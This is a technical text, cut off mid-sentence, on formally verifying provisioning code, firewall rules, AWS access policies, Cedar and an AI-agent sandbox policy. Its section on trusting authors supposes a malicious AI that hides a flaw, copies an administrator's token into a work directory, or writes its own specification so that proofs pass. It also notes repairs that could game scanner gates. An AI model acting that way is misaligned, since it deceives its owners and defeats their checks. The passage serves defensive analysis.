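- A specification is deterministic if, for each starting state, every permitted order of steps gives the same result.
- It is idempotent if applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once.
- It is convergent if repeated runs bring the machine from any suitable starting state to the specified state and keep it there.

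Of these properties, only convergence is defined in terms of the specified state. A manifest that fails on every machine is both deterministic and idempotent, so determinism and idempotence alone cannot establish that provisioning produces the specified state.

The following manifest, adapted from an example by Shambaugh and colleagues, sets up an account for the coding agent:

```
package { 'git': ensure => present }
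file { '/home/agent/.gitconfig': content => '...' }
user { 'agent': ensure => present, managehome => true }
```

Puppet can process three resources in six orders. In three of them it tries to write the file before it has created the account, and fails because the directory `/home/agent` does not exist. The author has to add the missing dependency:

```
User['agent'] -> File['/home/agent/.gitconfig']
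```

A test can easily miss this mistake because Puppet may happen to use a working order, and all six orders work on a machine that already has the account.

Some mistakes produce no error message. On Ubuntu 14.04, the Go compiler needed Perl. Shambaugh and colleagues consider a manifest that specifies that Go should be present and Perl absent. If Puppet removes Perl first, installing Go reinstalls Perl. If it installs Go first, removing Perl also removes Go. Puppet reports success in both cases.

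Adding a dependency so that Puppet always removes Perl first makes the manifest deterministic but not idempotent. Puppet checks which packages are present before it acts. If both Perl and Go are present, it removes Perl, which also removes Go, and does nothing more. On the next run it finds neither package and installs Go, which brings Perl back. The machine alternates between two states, neither of which is the specified one. No ordering can fix this, because the specification describes a state that cannot exist. The seL4 theorem covers only well-formed specifications, which excludes ones like this, but Puppet has no equivalent check.

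People writing Puppet manifests could avoid nondeterminism by putting all resources in a fixed order, but then they could not easily combine manifests. If one module installs `make` before `m4` and another does the reverse, Puppet finds a cycle in the combined graph and does not run.

### How Rehearsal checks every order

Shambaugh and colleagues built Rehearsal, a program that checks a Puppet manifest for determinism before anyone applies it. It translates each resource into a small language called FS, whose programs can create, copy and delete files, create directories, and test what exists at a path. FS has no loops, so its programs always finish. In simplified form, two of the resources above become:

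```
user:  if (none?(/home/agent)) mkdir(/home/agent)
file:  if (file?(/home/agent/.gitconfig)) rm(/home/agent/.gitconfig);
       creat(/home/agent/.gitconfig, "...")
```

Both `mkdir` and `creat` fail if the parent directory is missing. For a package, Rehearsal looks up the files the package installs and generates a program that creates them all.

The manifest then defines a function that takes a starting file system and returns the set of possible outcomes, with failure counting as an outcome. The manifest is deterministic if this set has exactly one member for every starting file system. Rehearsal gives the SMT solver Z3 the opposite claim:

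`there are a starting state and two permitted orders whose outcomes differ`

For the manifest without the dependency, the solver can return "sat" with a starting state in which `/home` exists but `/home/agent` does not. With the dependency, it returns "unsat". Shambaugh and colleagues proved that, within their model, the formula has a solution exactly when the manifest is nondeterministic. Deleting a directory, or testing whether it is empty, depends on files that the manifest never mentions. Rehearsal therefore adds an invented file to each such directory, so that the solver also checks the case where the directory is not empty.

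The number of orders grows very quickly. Ten unrelated resources already have more than 3.6 million. Rehearsal reduces the work in three ways:

- If a resource commutes with everything that could run before or after it, Rehearsal tries it in only one position. The usual test for this, that neither program touches what the other writes, fails for packages because many of them create shared directories such as `/usr/bin`. Rehearsal treats "make sure this directory exists" as a separate kind of effect, which two packages can both have without conflict.
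- If a resource commutes with everything that could run after it, Rehearsal removes it from the problem. In the example it can drop Git, which installs over 500 files.
- If a resource has to stay, Rehearsal ignores the files it writes that no other resource uses. A manifest might replace one configuration file of the Apache web server, which leaves more than 200 other files that the solver need not track.

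The team tested 13 configurations from public repositories. Six had determinism bugs, one of them previously unknown. Most of these lacked a dependency between a package and its configuration file, and one lacked a dependency between a user account and that user's SSH keys. The team repaired all six and used Rehearsal to confirm that the repaired versions were deterministic and idempotent. Each determinism check took less than two seconds. Without the test for commuting resources, the checks on four configurations did not finish in ten minutes. An earlier prototype, which tried different orders in real containers, needed several hours for manifests with fewer than ten resources.

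Once a manifest is known to be deterministic, Rehearsal can pick any one order and treat the whole manifest as a single program *e*. To check idempotence, it then only has to check whether running *e* twice always gives the same result as running it once. Rehearsal can also check that a given file always ends up with specific contents, which is closer to a security property.

Rehearsal's results are only as accurate as its model of each resource. It cannot analyse manifests that run shell scripts, and the team chose test cases that avoid them. It also misses files created by a package's post-installation script. The paper's version of FS does not model file permissions, so it cannot distinguish a private key that only its owner can read from one that every user can read. Shambaugh and colleagues expect permissions to be easy to add.

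Rehearsal has to check each manifest separately because some manifests are nondeterministic, so no theorem could guarantee determinism for all of them. A stricter language can avoid the need for separate checks. In CloudMake, a Microsoft build system, every command declares its inputs and outputs, and Shambaugh and colleagues cite a machine-checked proof that its scripts have no such races. A thesis, *Semantics and provenance of configuration programming language μPuppet*, also models Puppet's behaviour formally, to trace a configuration error to its cause in the specification.

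### From security requirements to firewall rules

*Provably Secure Networks* (Diekmann, 2017) starts a step earlier, with the security requirements for a network. Diekmann used Isabelle/HOL, as the seL4 team did. His tool, topoS, derives a network policy from the requirements and turns it into configurations for firewalls and other devices. One case study is a news website with a web frontend, an application server, a database and a log server.

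1. **Requirements.** The administrator picks requirement types from a library and labels the machines. In the case study, the database holds confidential data, only the application server may contact it, the log server must not pass anything on, and the frontend must be reachable from the internet. topoS fills in missing labels with secure defaults.
2. **Policy.** topoS starts with a graph in which every machine may contact every other, and removes connections until the requirements hold. The administrator can edit the result, and topoS checks it again. Diekmann's administrator removed the frontend's permission to open connections to the internet.
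3. **Replies.** The policy shows who may start a connection but not whether the other side may answer. Visitors to the website need answers. The log server, however, receives messages over a one-way protocol, and if it could reply, confidential log data could leak. topoS calculates which connections can safely allow replies.
4. **Device rules.** topoS writes the result as rules for the Linux firewall, iptables, or for another device.

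Diekmann proved the automatic parts of steps 1 to 3 correct for all inputs, so administrators do not have to prove anything. He did not verify step 4 in general, because it only rewrites the policy in another syntax. Instead, he checked its output with a second tool, fffuu, which reads iptables rules and works out which machines may contact which others. For the firewall in the case study, fffuu reconstructed exactly the intended policy. This check is weaker than a theorem about the rule generator, but it is just as useful for a single firewall if fffuu is correct.

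Unverified checkers can be wrong. Diekmann ran an older tool, ITVal, on the firewall of a network storage device that treats the local network differently from all other addresses. ITVal wrongly reported that all addresses had the same access. iptables has more than 200 features for matching packets, and many analysis tools do not support them all. Diekmann therefore wrote a formal model of how iptables filters packets and proved fffuu correct against it. The proof does not cover the kernel code that does the filtering.

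The policy refers to machines by name, while a firewall sees addresses and cables. Diekmann lists three assumptions that connect them: the network must allow exactly the connections in the policy, each address must really belong to the machine it stands for, and the device must treat replies as the policy expects. How well they hold depends on the deployment:

| Deployment | What ties addresses to machines | What remains open |
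|---|---|---|
| Central firewall | A separate cable for each machine, plus rules against forged addresses that fffuu checks | An attacker must not have access to the cables |
| Central VPN server | A certificate for each machine; the server assigns the addresses | The server and the certificates must be trustworthy |
| Programmable switch | Switch rules that reject forged addresses | Address look-ups can leak some information, and tracking replies needs an extra feature |
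| Docker containers | Nothing by default; Diekmann assumes a secure set-up | A container with access to raw network sockets can forge addresses |

Docker runs programs in containers, which are isolated environments that share one kernel. This case is the closest to the coding agent's sandbox and requires the largest assumption. fffuu can read Docker's own firewall rules together with the generated ones, but it cannot determine whether one container can impersonate another.

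For the coding agent, topoS could derive rules that let the sandbox contact only the proxy, but it could not derive the restriction to GET requests. The owners also remain responsible for whether the specification captures their intent. Diekmann notes that data can leak if an administrator forgets to label a source as confidential.

### Why Terraform has no equivalent theorem

A correctness theorem for Terraform would look like the one for the seL4 initialiser, with `apply` as the program. Its proof would need a Hoare triple for every provider call, like those the seL4 team proved for kernel calls. Cloud providers publish documentation and lists of permitted fields, but no formal semantics of their interfaces. Without formal semantics, nobody can prove, for example, that creating a network does not also create a default rule that lets traffic in.

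Researchers would have to keep revising such a semantics, because providers change their schemas and default values and withdraw resource types (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code*). This may also be why formal work has concentrated on the configuration languages. But Shambaugh and colleagues report a warning from Anderson and Herry, who modelled an earlier configuration language, that popular languages gain features faster than formal models can follow.

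Another obstacle is that other administrators and automatic services can change objects in a cloud account while `apply` runs, whereas the seL4 proof treats the initialiser as the only program running.

`apply` can also stop halfway. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) gives the example of a Terraform file that is syntactically valid and passes a linter, but fails during provisioning because it names an outdated machine image. Terraform does not undo completed steps. If it creates the coding agent's server and then fails to create the firewall rule, the server runs with the provider's default network access. The owners can reduce this risk by making the server depend on the rule, so that Terraform creates the server last, as the seL4 initialiser starts threads last.

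One can still prove properties of the Terraform file itself, for example that no storage resource in it allows public access, but someone first has to translate that requirement into a logical formula. According to *Safe Autoformalization* (2026), which studies automatic translation for templates on Amazon's cloud, there are so many changing requirements that only automation is viable, and a wrong translation can compromise safety. Even with a correct translation, a proof about the file extends to the cloud only if the provider's interpretation of the file matches the one used in the formula.

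### Infrastructure code written by language models

Language models can now write such files, though not reliably. Khan and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark of 458 cloud set-up tasks on which GPT-4 solved 19% on the first try. In their own tests on the same benchmark, GPT-5 scored 55 when it could look up relevant examples and 74 when several AI agents divided the work and corrected it using feedback from checking tools. Syntax is no longer the main problem. *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026) notes that many wrong answers on this benchmark were syntactically correct but did not produce the required infrastructure.

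Chauhan (2026), in *IaC-Guard-V*, studied repairs. The benchmark has 50 Terraform files and 20 for Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. Each contains a known security problem that the scanner Checkov detects. After a model has tried to repair the file, four "gates" assess the result:

1. **Syntax:** Checkov can read the repaired file.
2. **Target issue:** the rule that the original file broke no longer appears among the failures.
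3. **Regressions:** the repaired file breaks no rule that the original did not break.
4. **Patch size:** the number of changed lines. This is recorded for information and cannot cause a repair to fail.

Each model attempted repairs under three conditions. With a plain prompt, it was told only to fix the security problem. With a structured prompt, it was also told which rule was broken and where. With feedback, it started from the structured prompt and, if the repair failed, received the gate results and could retry up to twice. The table shows the share of Terraform repairs that passed the first three gates.

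| Model | Plain prompt | Structured prompt | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 32% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 42% | 70% |

All the Terraform repairs were syntactically valid, including those that missed the problem. In one case, the problem was an unencrypted server disk, but the model removed the server's public network address instead. A hurried reviewer might have accepted this change because it looks like a security improvement. The model encrypted the disk once it was given the scanner's output. The Kubernetes files were easier, and both Claude models repaired all 20 without feedback.

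The improvement from 32–50% to 68–92% is large, but the comparison favours feedback because the model gets up to three attempts and the scanner that provides the feedback also grades the result. Some bad repairs could also pass. If a file contains several resources, a model could satisfy the second gate by deleting the faulty one. The third gate compares only the names of broken rules, so a second violation of a rule that the file already broke elsewhere would pass. Chauhan acknowledges that the study relies on a single scanner, and that the files come from the scanner's own test suite and may be simpler than real ones.

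Checkov is a linter, and the experiment never deployed anything. A repair that passes all these gates could therefore still fail during `apply` or produce a cloud configuration that violates the owners' policy.

Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, come closer to a proof. Their tool, Astrogator, checks code that a language model has generated for Ansible, which configures remote machines by running a list of tasks on them. The user's request is expressed in a formal language that resembles ordinary English, and the user confirms that this version is correct. Astrogator then explores the code symbolically, covering many possible machine states at once, and checks whether it meets the request. On 21 tasks, it verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%.

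Some of the errors were subtle. To set an environment variable called `key`, a program should replace the line that begins with `key=`. Some generated programs looked for any line beginning with `key`, so they could overwrite a different variable, such as `keys`. A test on a machine with no such variable would not reveal the mistake.

### Does a proof remove the need to trust the author?

Formal verification could remove the need to trust whoever wrote the provisioning code. The author supplies a proof with the code, and a theorem prover checks the proof. If the proof passes, the code meets the specification, even if the author was a careless engineer or an AI system with aims of its own.

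A proof covering all possible inputs also protects against attacks that nobody has thought of. Suppose the author hides a flaw in the code that lets an outsider run arbitrary commands during provisioning. The outsider could then produce a state that violates the specification, so the proof would fail, even though the specification has no rule about hidden flaws. Linters and tests don't offer this protection, because an author who knows what they check for can avoid it.

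A proof protects only what the specification and the model cover. Suppose an AI system writes the set-up script for the coding agent, with a proof that the agent can write only in `/work` and connect only to the proxy. The script could still copy the administrator's token into a file in `/work`, and the proof would remain valid because the specification does not restrict the directory's initial contents. Similarly, if the model omits file permissions, a script could make a private key readable by everyone without invalidating the proof.

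Councilman and colleagues describe this gap using two sets of programs. *U* contains the programs the user would accept, and *S* contains those that satisfy the specification. If the specification is good, *S* contains all of *U*, but usually other programs too. For instance, a request to create a file may leave out who should own it and who may read it. A proof shows only that the program is in *S*, so the user might still not accept it.

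Where the specification leaves choices open, an honest author will usually make sensible ones, but a malicious author can look for a harmful program that still satisfies the specification. Owners who do not trust the author so need a more complete specification, and they need to control it. If the same AI system writes both the code and the specification, it can leave out any requirement that its code would fail, and the proof will be of little use. Astrogator therefore has the user confirm the formal request, and topoS draws the policy as a graph that an administrator can inspect.

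The strength of the argument therefore depends on what is being configured. A packet filter does little besides accept or reject packets, and Diekmann's model covers that behaviour in detail, so an untrusted author of firewall rules can hide little from fffuu. Terraform users have no formal model of the provider to use in a proof, so the owners still have to trust the author or review the code themselves.

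## Checking access policies and credential scopes with logic solvers

Cloud providers publish no formal semantics for creating servers or networks, but Amazon has built a formal model of the rules that decide who may access what in its cloud, AWS. AWS uses this model with SMT solvers to answer questions about its customers' access policies. The same method can check a credential such as a token, because the policy behind the token determines what its holder can do.

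### An access policy as a formula

An AWS access policy is a list of statements. Each statement allows or denies certain actions on certain resources by certain principals, which are the users, roles or services that make requests. It may also set conditions, such as the network a request must come from. AWS grants a request if an allow statement matches it and no deny statement does, and refuses it otherwise.

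Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, the tool that translates such a policy into a formula. The formula has a variable for each part of a request: *p* for the principal, *a* for the action, *r* for the resource, and further variables for the conditions. If A₁, …, Aₘ are the formulas for the allow statements and D₁, …, Dₙ those for the deny statements, the whole policy becomes

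`(A₁ ∨ … ∨ Aₘ) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ … ∨ Dₙ)`

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The formula is true for exactly those requests that the policy allows.

In one of their examples, a lecturer stores an exam and its answers in a folder called `cs240`. The policy lets everyone read the folder but denies students the answers:

`(a = "getObject" ∧ r matches "cs240/*") ∧ ¬(a = "getObject" ∧ p = "students" ∧ r = "cs240/Answer.pdf")`

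The lecturer was thinking only of students and teaching assistants, but the formula is also true for any stranger on the internet, who can therefore read everything in the folder, including the answers.

In another example, a message queue should accept messages from only one source. Adding the prefix `ForAllValues` to the policy's condition changes its meaning to "if the request names a source, that source is the right one". A request that names no source satisfies this condition, so anyone can send messages to the queue. The two versions of the policy differ by one word, and a reviewer would need to know how the prefix treats missing values to notice the problem.

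### Comparing a policy with a bound

Zelkova's basic operation is to compare two policies. A policy P is no more permissive than a bound Q if Q allows every request that P allows. This fails for a particular request only if P allows it and Q does not. Therefore:

`P is no more permissive than Q exactly when P ∧ ¬Q has no solution.`

Suppose the coding agent's code host controls its tokens with AWS policies and has two actions, `GitPull` for reading a repository and `GitPush` for changing it. The owners want the token only to read the repository `shop`, so their bound Q allows only `GitPull`. The actual policy P allows `Git*`, where the wildcard `*` matches any ending.

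```
P:        p = "agent" ∧ "Git" prefixOf a ∧ r = "shop"
Q:        p = "agent" ∧ a = "GitPull" ∧ r = "shop"
P ∧ ¬Q:   p = "agent" ∧ "Git" prefixOf a ∧ r = "shop" ∧ a ≠ "GitPull"
```

The last line is already simplified. ¬Q requires at least one of the three parts of Q to be false, and P fixes the principal and the resource, so only the action can differ. The solver returns "sat" with the request

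`p = "agent", a = "GitPush", r = "shop"`

which shows that the token can change the repository. If the author replaces `Git*` with `GitPull`, the solver returns "unsat", and no request can exceed the bound. The action is an ordinary string in this formula, so the solver could equally have returned `GitX`, which the code host does not offer. Adding the list of real actions to the formula prevents such answers. In the 2018 version, Zelkova reported only the verdict, and the team planned to show users the request as well.

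The reverse query, Q ∧ ¬P, looks for something the owners want to permit but the policy blocks. It has no solution here, so the agent can at least do its work. Together, the two queries show whether P is equivalent to Q, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable, meaning each allows something the other does not.

The owners write Q in the same policy language as P, so they don't need to learn a logical notation. A bound that expresses a single requirement must also allow every action unrelated to that requirement. For the requirement "files may be read only from the university's network", the bound allows reading from that network and every other action from anywhere. The only requests it excludes are reads from outside the network.

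### Strings, addresses and competing solvers

Wildcards make the problem hard. Backes and colleagues state that it is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the input. No known method is fast on all such problems. In practice, Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly selected questions within 160 milliseconds.

Zelkova keeps most formulas simple by translating patterns with one or two `*` wildcards into conditions on how a string begins, how it ends and what it contains. For example, the pattern `ab*bc` requires a string to begin with `ab` and end with `bc`. The string `abc` meets both conditions by using the same `b` twice but does not match the pattern, so Zelkova excludes it explicitly. With more wildcards, the order of the pieces also matters, and Zelkova switches to regular expressions, a more general notation for text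 patterns.

Zelkova represents a network address as a row of 32 bits. The range `11.22.33.0/24` contains all addresses that share the first 24 bits, and `11.22.0.0/16` those that share the first 16. The solver can then prove that a rule for the first range permits nothing outside the second. Zelkova sometimes has to count addresses too, because it classes a policy as public if, among other conditions, the policy admits more than a certain number of them. Counting is not a core feature of SMT solvers, but D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues found two ways to express the test as a single solver query in *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (2024). Their approach took less than three seconds for 99.999% of the policies they evaluated.

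Zelkova runs several solvers in parallel and uses the first answer. In 2018 these were Z3, CVC4 (another general solver) and Z3Automata, AWS's extension of Z3 for regular expressions. Out of a million queries with a solution, Z3 was fastest on 959,543, CVC4 on 39,932 and Z3Automata on 525. AWS still needs Z3Automata because the other two solvers never finish on some of those queries. By 2022, AWS was running about a billion solver queries a day, so even very rare failures affected customers.

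If a check for public access times out, AWS treats the storage as public and blocks outside access. This is the safe choice, but it means a solver upgrade can lock out legitimate users if the new version is slower on their policy. When AWS wanted to replace CVC4 with its successor, it found the new version slower on some queries and ended up running both.

### Findings that a person can read

Checking a policy by comparison requires someone to write the bound, and few customers know how. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, by Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, describes a method for finding who has access instead of checking whether the policy is correct. This method is the engine of IAM Access Analyzer, which AWS launched in December 2019. The tool produces a short list of findings, and the user decides whether each one is intended.

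In their example, the first statement allows requests from networks A and B, and the second allows requests from organisation 2. The third denies requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1. The combined effect is:

| | Organisation 1 | Organisation 2 | Any other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network A** | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| **Network B** | allowed | denied | denied |
| **Any other** | denied | allowed | denied |

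Three findings are enough to report all five allowed cells: "network A", "organisation 2", and "network B together with organisation 1". The algorithm finds them by starting with the broadest possible finding and narrowing it only when necessary.

1. It starts with "anyone" and asks Zelkova whether the policy allows a request that none of the narrower findings would cover. Such a request would have to come from another network and another organisation. The policy denies these requests, so the algorithm splits "anyone" into network A, network B, organisation 1 and organisation 2.
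2. The policy allows requests from network A by unlisted organisations, so "network A" becomes a finding. "Organisation 2" becomes one in the same way. "Network B" and "organisation 1" are too broad, so the algorithm splits them further.
3. The only remaining combination that the existing findings do not cover is network B with organisation 1. The policy allows it, and the algorithm stops.

This takes six queries instead of nine, and the difference grows with the number of fields. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues proved that the findings cover every request the policy allows, that no finding could be replaced by narrower ones without losing an allowed request, and that none is redundant. So if a user judges every finding to be safe, the whole policy is safe. But the findings can also cover requests that the policy denies. For example, "Organisation 2" includes the denied requests from network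 B. The team accepted this because exact findings would need exceptions, which are harder to read.

The evaluation covered 165 of the more complicated policies among 1,387 that customers were using. For 64% of these, the algorithm produced at most a fifth of the possible number of findings. The average time per finding was under 430 milliseconds for all but one policy.

For the coding agent's policy, a similar summary would list "agent: any action beginning with `Git` on `shop`". An owner who knows that `GitPush` exists could spot the mistake without having written a bound. The summary therefore gives some evidence for the intent claim, provided the owner reads it carefully.

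### When several policies apply to one credential

A single policy rarely determines what a credential can do on AWS. The main types are:

| Policy | What it applies to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Identity policy | The user or role that makes the request | Grants permissions |
| Permissions boundary | The same user or role | Limits what the identity policy can grant |
| Resource policy | The resource, such as a storage bucket | Grants access to particular accounts, users or roles |
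| Organisation-wide limits | Accounts or resources in an organisation | Limit what the other policies can grant |

The credential's effective authority is the set of requests that AWS allows once it has applied all of them. Barnett, D’Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, show why one cannot obtain it by checking each policy alone and combining the answers. Adapted to the coding agent, their example has a role called `agent` in account 111 and a repository in account 222. They consider three cases:

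- The repository's policy grants access to account 111, but `agent` has no identity policy. AWS refuses the request.
- The identity policy of `agent` grants access, but the repository has no policy. AWS refuses again.
- Both policies exist. AWS allows the request.

The first two cases suggest that both policies must allow the request. But the repository's policy names only account 111, so if Zelkova checks this policy alone with `agent` as the principal, it also finds no access in the third case and misses a real permission. By granting access to the account, the repository's owner lets the account's administrator choose which users and roles receive it, and the administrator may choose `agent` without the owner knowing.

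The tool that Barnett and colleagues built, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, represents this delegation explicitly. It evaluates the repository's policy twice, once for the role and once for its account. In simplified form, a role can access a resource in another account if

```
identity policy allows the role
∧ permissions boundary allows the role
∧ organisation-wide limits allow the request
∧ (resource policy allows the role ∨ resource policy allows the role's account)
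∧ no policy explicitly denies the request
```

The tool uses Zelkova for each individual policy and joins the results into one formula, so all parts must refer to the same request. Different rules apply within a single account, and the full model covers more kinds of principal.

To check the formula, the team compared their model, the Java code that makes the real decisions, and a program they wrote from AWS's public documentation. About 1,500 test cases covered every combination of policy types and of whether each policy allows the request, explicitly denies it or doesn't mention it. The model and the Java code agreed every time. The documentation missed two edge cases, one involving permissions boundaries, and AWS corrected the documentation. Before then, a customer who carefully modelled the documentation could have proved something false about the service.

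These tests provide good evidence about how AWS combines policies but little about the details inside each policy, which the team left out because Zelkova had been in production for over seven years. The Java code is not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison.

The median answer takes 182 milliseconds, which is quick enough for everyday use. One team at Amazon runs the tool before changing its organisation-wide limits, to check that the new limits still block all access that should remain forbidden and keep every permission the team's applications need.

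### Chains of roles

On AWS, a program acting under one role can assume another if the policies of both permit it, and then has the second role's permissions. Suppose `agent` may only read the repository but may assume `build`, which runs tests, and `build` may assume `deploy`, which can push changes. No policy for `agent` mentions pushing, yet the agent can push in three steps:

`agent —assume→ build —assume→ deploy —push→ shop`

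A deny statement in the identity policy of `agent` would not help, because AWS applies the policy of `deploy` once the agent has assumed that role.

Assuming a role is itself a request, so a solver can decide for each pair of roles whether the first may assume the second. The answers form a graph, and an ordinary search finds every role that `agent` can reach. Its full authority is then the union:

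`authority(agent) = all requests allowed to agent or to any role that agent can reach`

The take-grant model traces capabilities in much the same way. According to *SkyEye* (2025), common tools for analysing AWS permissions usually examine each identity alone, so they can miss chains like this even if they list every identity's permissions completely. The owners should therefore apply the bound Q to every role that the token's role can reach.

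Even this calculation covers only who can make which request, not where data goes afterwards. If `agent` may write to a folder that `deploy` reads and publishes, the agent can publish data without assuming any role. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) addresses this problem for internet-connected devices. It considers all the devices' policies together and builds a graph of possible flows. According to the paper, no earlier work on such policies had done this.

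### Cedar, a language designed for analysis

AWS created its original policy language before Zelkova existed, and some policies defeat the solvers. Cedar, which AWS's *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023) announced as open source, is a newer language that its designers restricted so that solvers could analyse it. Developers use it for permissions in their own applications, and Amazon's AgentCore uses it for AI agents' tool calls. A Cedar policy for the coding agent might read:

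```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"coder",
  action == Action::"read",
  resource in Group::"shop"
);
forbid (principal, action, resource)
when { resource.confidential };
```

The first rule lets the agent read everything in the group `shop`, and the second forbids all access to confidential resources. As in AWS policies, a request needs at least one matching `permit`, and any matching `forbid` overrides it.

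Cedar ignores any rule it cannot evaluate, such as one that refers to an attribute that does not exist. An author who misspells `confidential` in the second rule would therefore make confidential files readable, and no refused request would alert them to the mistake. Cedar's validator prevents this by comparing the rules with a schema, which lists the types of object in the application and their attributes. Validation is optional, so the owners have to make sure that somebody runs it.

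*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy language whose rules have no side effects or general loops and can multiply an integer only by a constant. With these restrictions, every validated rule has a decidable, sound and complete translation into logic. Decidable means that some procedure always reaches a yes or no. Sound means that if the analysis finds no violation, there is none. Complete means that every violation it reports can really occur.

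Groups made completeness difficult to achieve. Cedar groups can belong to other groups, but memberships can't form a cycle. If the formula omits this rule, the solver may report an impossible violation in which team A belongs to team B and B belongs to A. Stating the rule for all possible teams would make the problem undecidable. But a policy can only refer to a limited number of objects, so the translation states the rule for those objects alone, and Cutler and colleagues proved that this is enough. On their three example applications, translating and solving a query took 75 milliseconds on average.

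In 2024, the proofs about the translation existed only on paper. In June 2025, AWS released the translator as open source, with proofs in the Lean theorem prover. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* demonstrates it on a photo-sharing application. The original policy let users view their own photos and any image that was not private. A developer split it into three simpler rules: owners may view their photos, everyone may view images, and nobody may view private files. The analysis found that the new version was less permissive, because the third rule also stopped owners from viewing their own private photos. Moving the exception for private files into the second rule made the two versions equivalent.

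### Testing the production code against the model

The Cedar code that makes decisions in real applications is written in Rust. AWS has not proved it correct. Instead, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe a combination of proofs and tests. They wrote a simple model of Cedar in Lean, with about 1,700 lines compared with 15,700 for the Rust code, and proved seven properties of it. Three of them describe how a decision depends on `permit` and `forbid` rules. The others state that:

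- the order of the rules does not affect the decision;
- Cedar can safely skip rules that it has identified as irrelevant to a request;
- rules that pass validation never cause a type error;
- every evaluation finishes.

To test whether the Rust code matches the model, the team generates millions of random policies and requests, runs both programs on them, and compares the results. Purely random inputs would mostly test error handling, because most policies would refer to objects that do not exist. One generator therefore creates a schema first, then data, policies and requests that fit it. The tests run for six hours a day on each part of the program.

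The proofs revealed four bugs and the tests another 21. In one case, the Rust program and the model disagreed because an external library misread network addresses, and the team later replaced the library. Eight of the 21 bugs were found by testing the reading and formatting of policy text, for which there is no Lean model.

The Lean proofs relate the formula to the model, but only tests relate the model to the Rust program, so AWS overstates what the proofs establish when it says they ensure that analysis results exactly match how policies behave in production. For the seL4 kernel, a refinement proof relates the model to the code. Disselkoen and colleagues considered verifying the Rust code directly but judged that the available tools could not yet handle enough of the language. Their method takes much less work, and daily testing makes a common error unlikely to go unnoticed for long, but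 it might miss an error that occurs only for a few unusual policies.

### What the formula leaves to the service

A solver checks a policy's text using a model of the service. If Zelkova meets a construct it does not support, it returns "unknown", which a cautious owner can treat as a failure. A construct that the model supports but gets wrong is more dangerous, because the solver may return "unsat" even though the service would allow the request.

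The formula also represents an action only by its name, so the solver can prove that the coding agent's token permits only `GitPull`, but not that `GitPull` leaves the repository unchanged. If a programming error let a specially crafted `GitPull` request delete a branch, the proof about the token would still be valid. The code host must also check every request against the policy. An application that uses Cedar has to send it each request with correct data, and the rules have no effect anywhere the application fails to do so. The owners also have to deliver the token to the agent without exposing it to others, because the policy gives the same access to anyone who steals the token.

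Outside AWS, there may not even be a model. *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (2025) notes that researchers have written a lot about AWS's tools but little about Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Many code hosts let users choose a token's scope from a short list of options, such as "read repository contents". The owners can write this scope as a formula and compare it with Q, but they would be guessing at what the host means by "read". They can partly check their guess by trying to push to a test repository with the token and seeing whether the host refuses.

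## Sandbox policies and credentials for AI agents

Because the coding agent's settings depend on one another, its owners have to judge them together. This is easier if all the settings are in one file, as in OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source runtime for AI agents. OpenShell includes a policy prover that uses the SMT solver Z3 to check what the settings allow in combination.

### What a policy declares

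An OpenShell policy for the coding agent might look like this:

```yaml
version: 1
filesystem_policy:
  read_only: [/usr, /lib]
  read_write: [/work]
landlock:
  compatibility: hard_requirement
process:
  run_as_user: "1500"
  run_as_group: "1500"
network_policies:
  code_host:
    endpoints:
      - host: code.example.com
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
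          - allow: { method: GET, path: "/acme/shop.git/**" }
        credential_binding: { provider: shop-token }
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/git
```

A working version would need a few more system paths, such as `/etc`. According to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, the agent cannot access any path missing from both file lists, and it cannot run as root. A network connection must match an entry's host, port and program. The `credential_binding` line attaches a stored credential to this host.

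All network traffic from the sandbox goes through a proxy. The proxy decrypts web traffic to check methods and addresses. It uses the kernel to identify which program opened each connection, so the agent cannot get access by naming its own script `git`.

OpenShell fixes the file and process settings when it creates a sandbox, and owners have to destroy and recreate the sandbox to change them. Owners can change network rules while the agent is running, so drift is mainly a concern for the network part of the policy.

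The example also shows how hard it is to express an intention in terms of HTTP methods. To fetch code, Git sends a GET request for the list of branches, then a POST request to an address ending in `git-upload-pack`. To push code, it sends a POST request to an address ending in `git-receive-pack`. A rule that allows only GET therefore blocks `git clone`, although cloning changes nothing on the server. OpenShell's `read-only` preset, which allows GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, also blocks it. To allow cloning, the owners would have to explicitly permit the POST request to `git-upload-pack`.

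### How two harmless settings combine

Suppose one engineer leaves out `protocol: rest` and the lines that depend on it. The proxy then checks only the host, port and program, and relays the connection without reading it, as NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* explains. This may look acceptable, because the agent can still reach only the one host it needs. A second engineer issues a token that can write as well as read. This may look acceptable too, because the network rules are supposed to block writes. The result depends on both decisions:

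| | Token can only read | Token can write |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy checks method and path** | Proxy blocks the push | Proxy blocks the push |
| **Proxy checks only host and port** | Code host refuses the push | Push succeeds |

The policy prover looks for combinations like the one in the bottom right cell. The OpenShell developer zredlined (2026), in *feat(prover): add OpenShell Policy Prover (OPP)*, described an early version that answers two questions:

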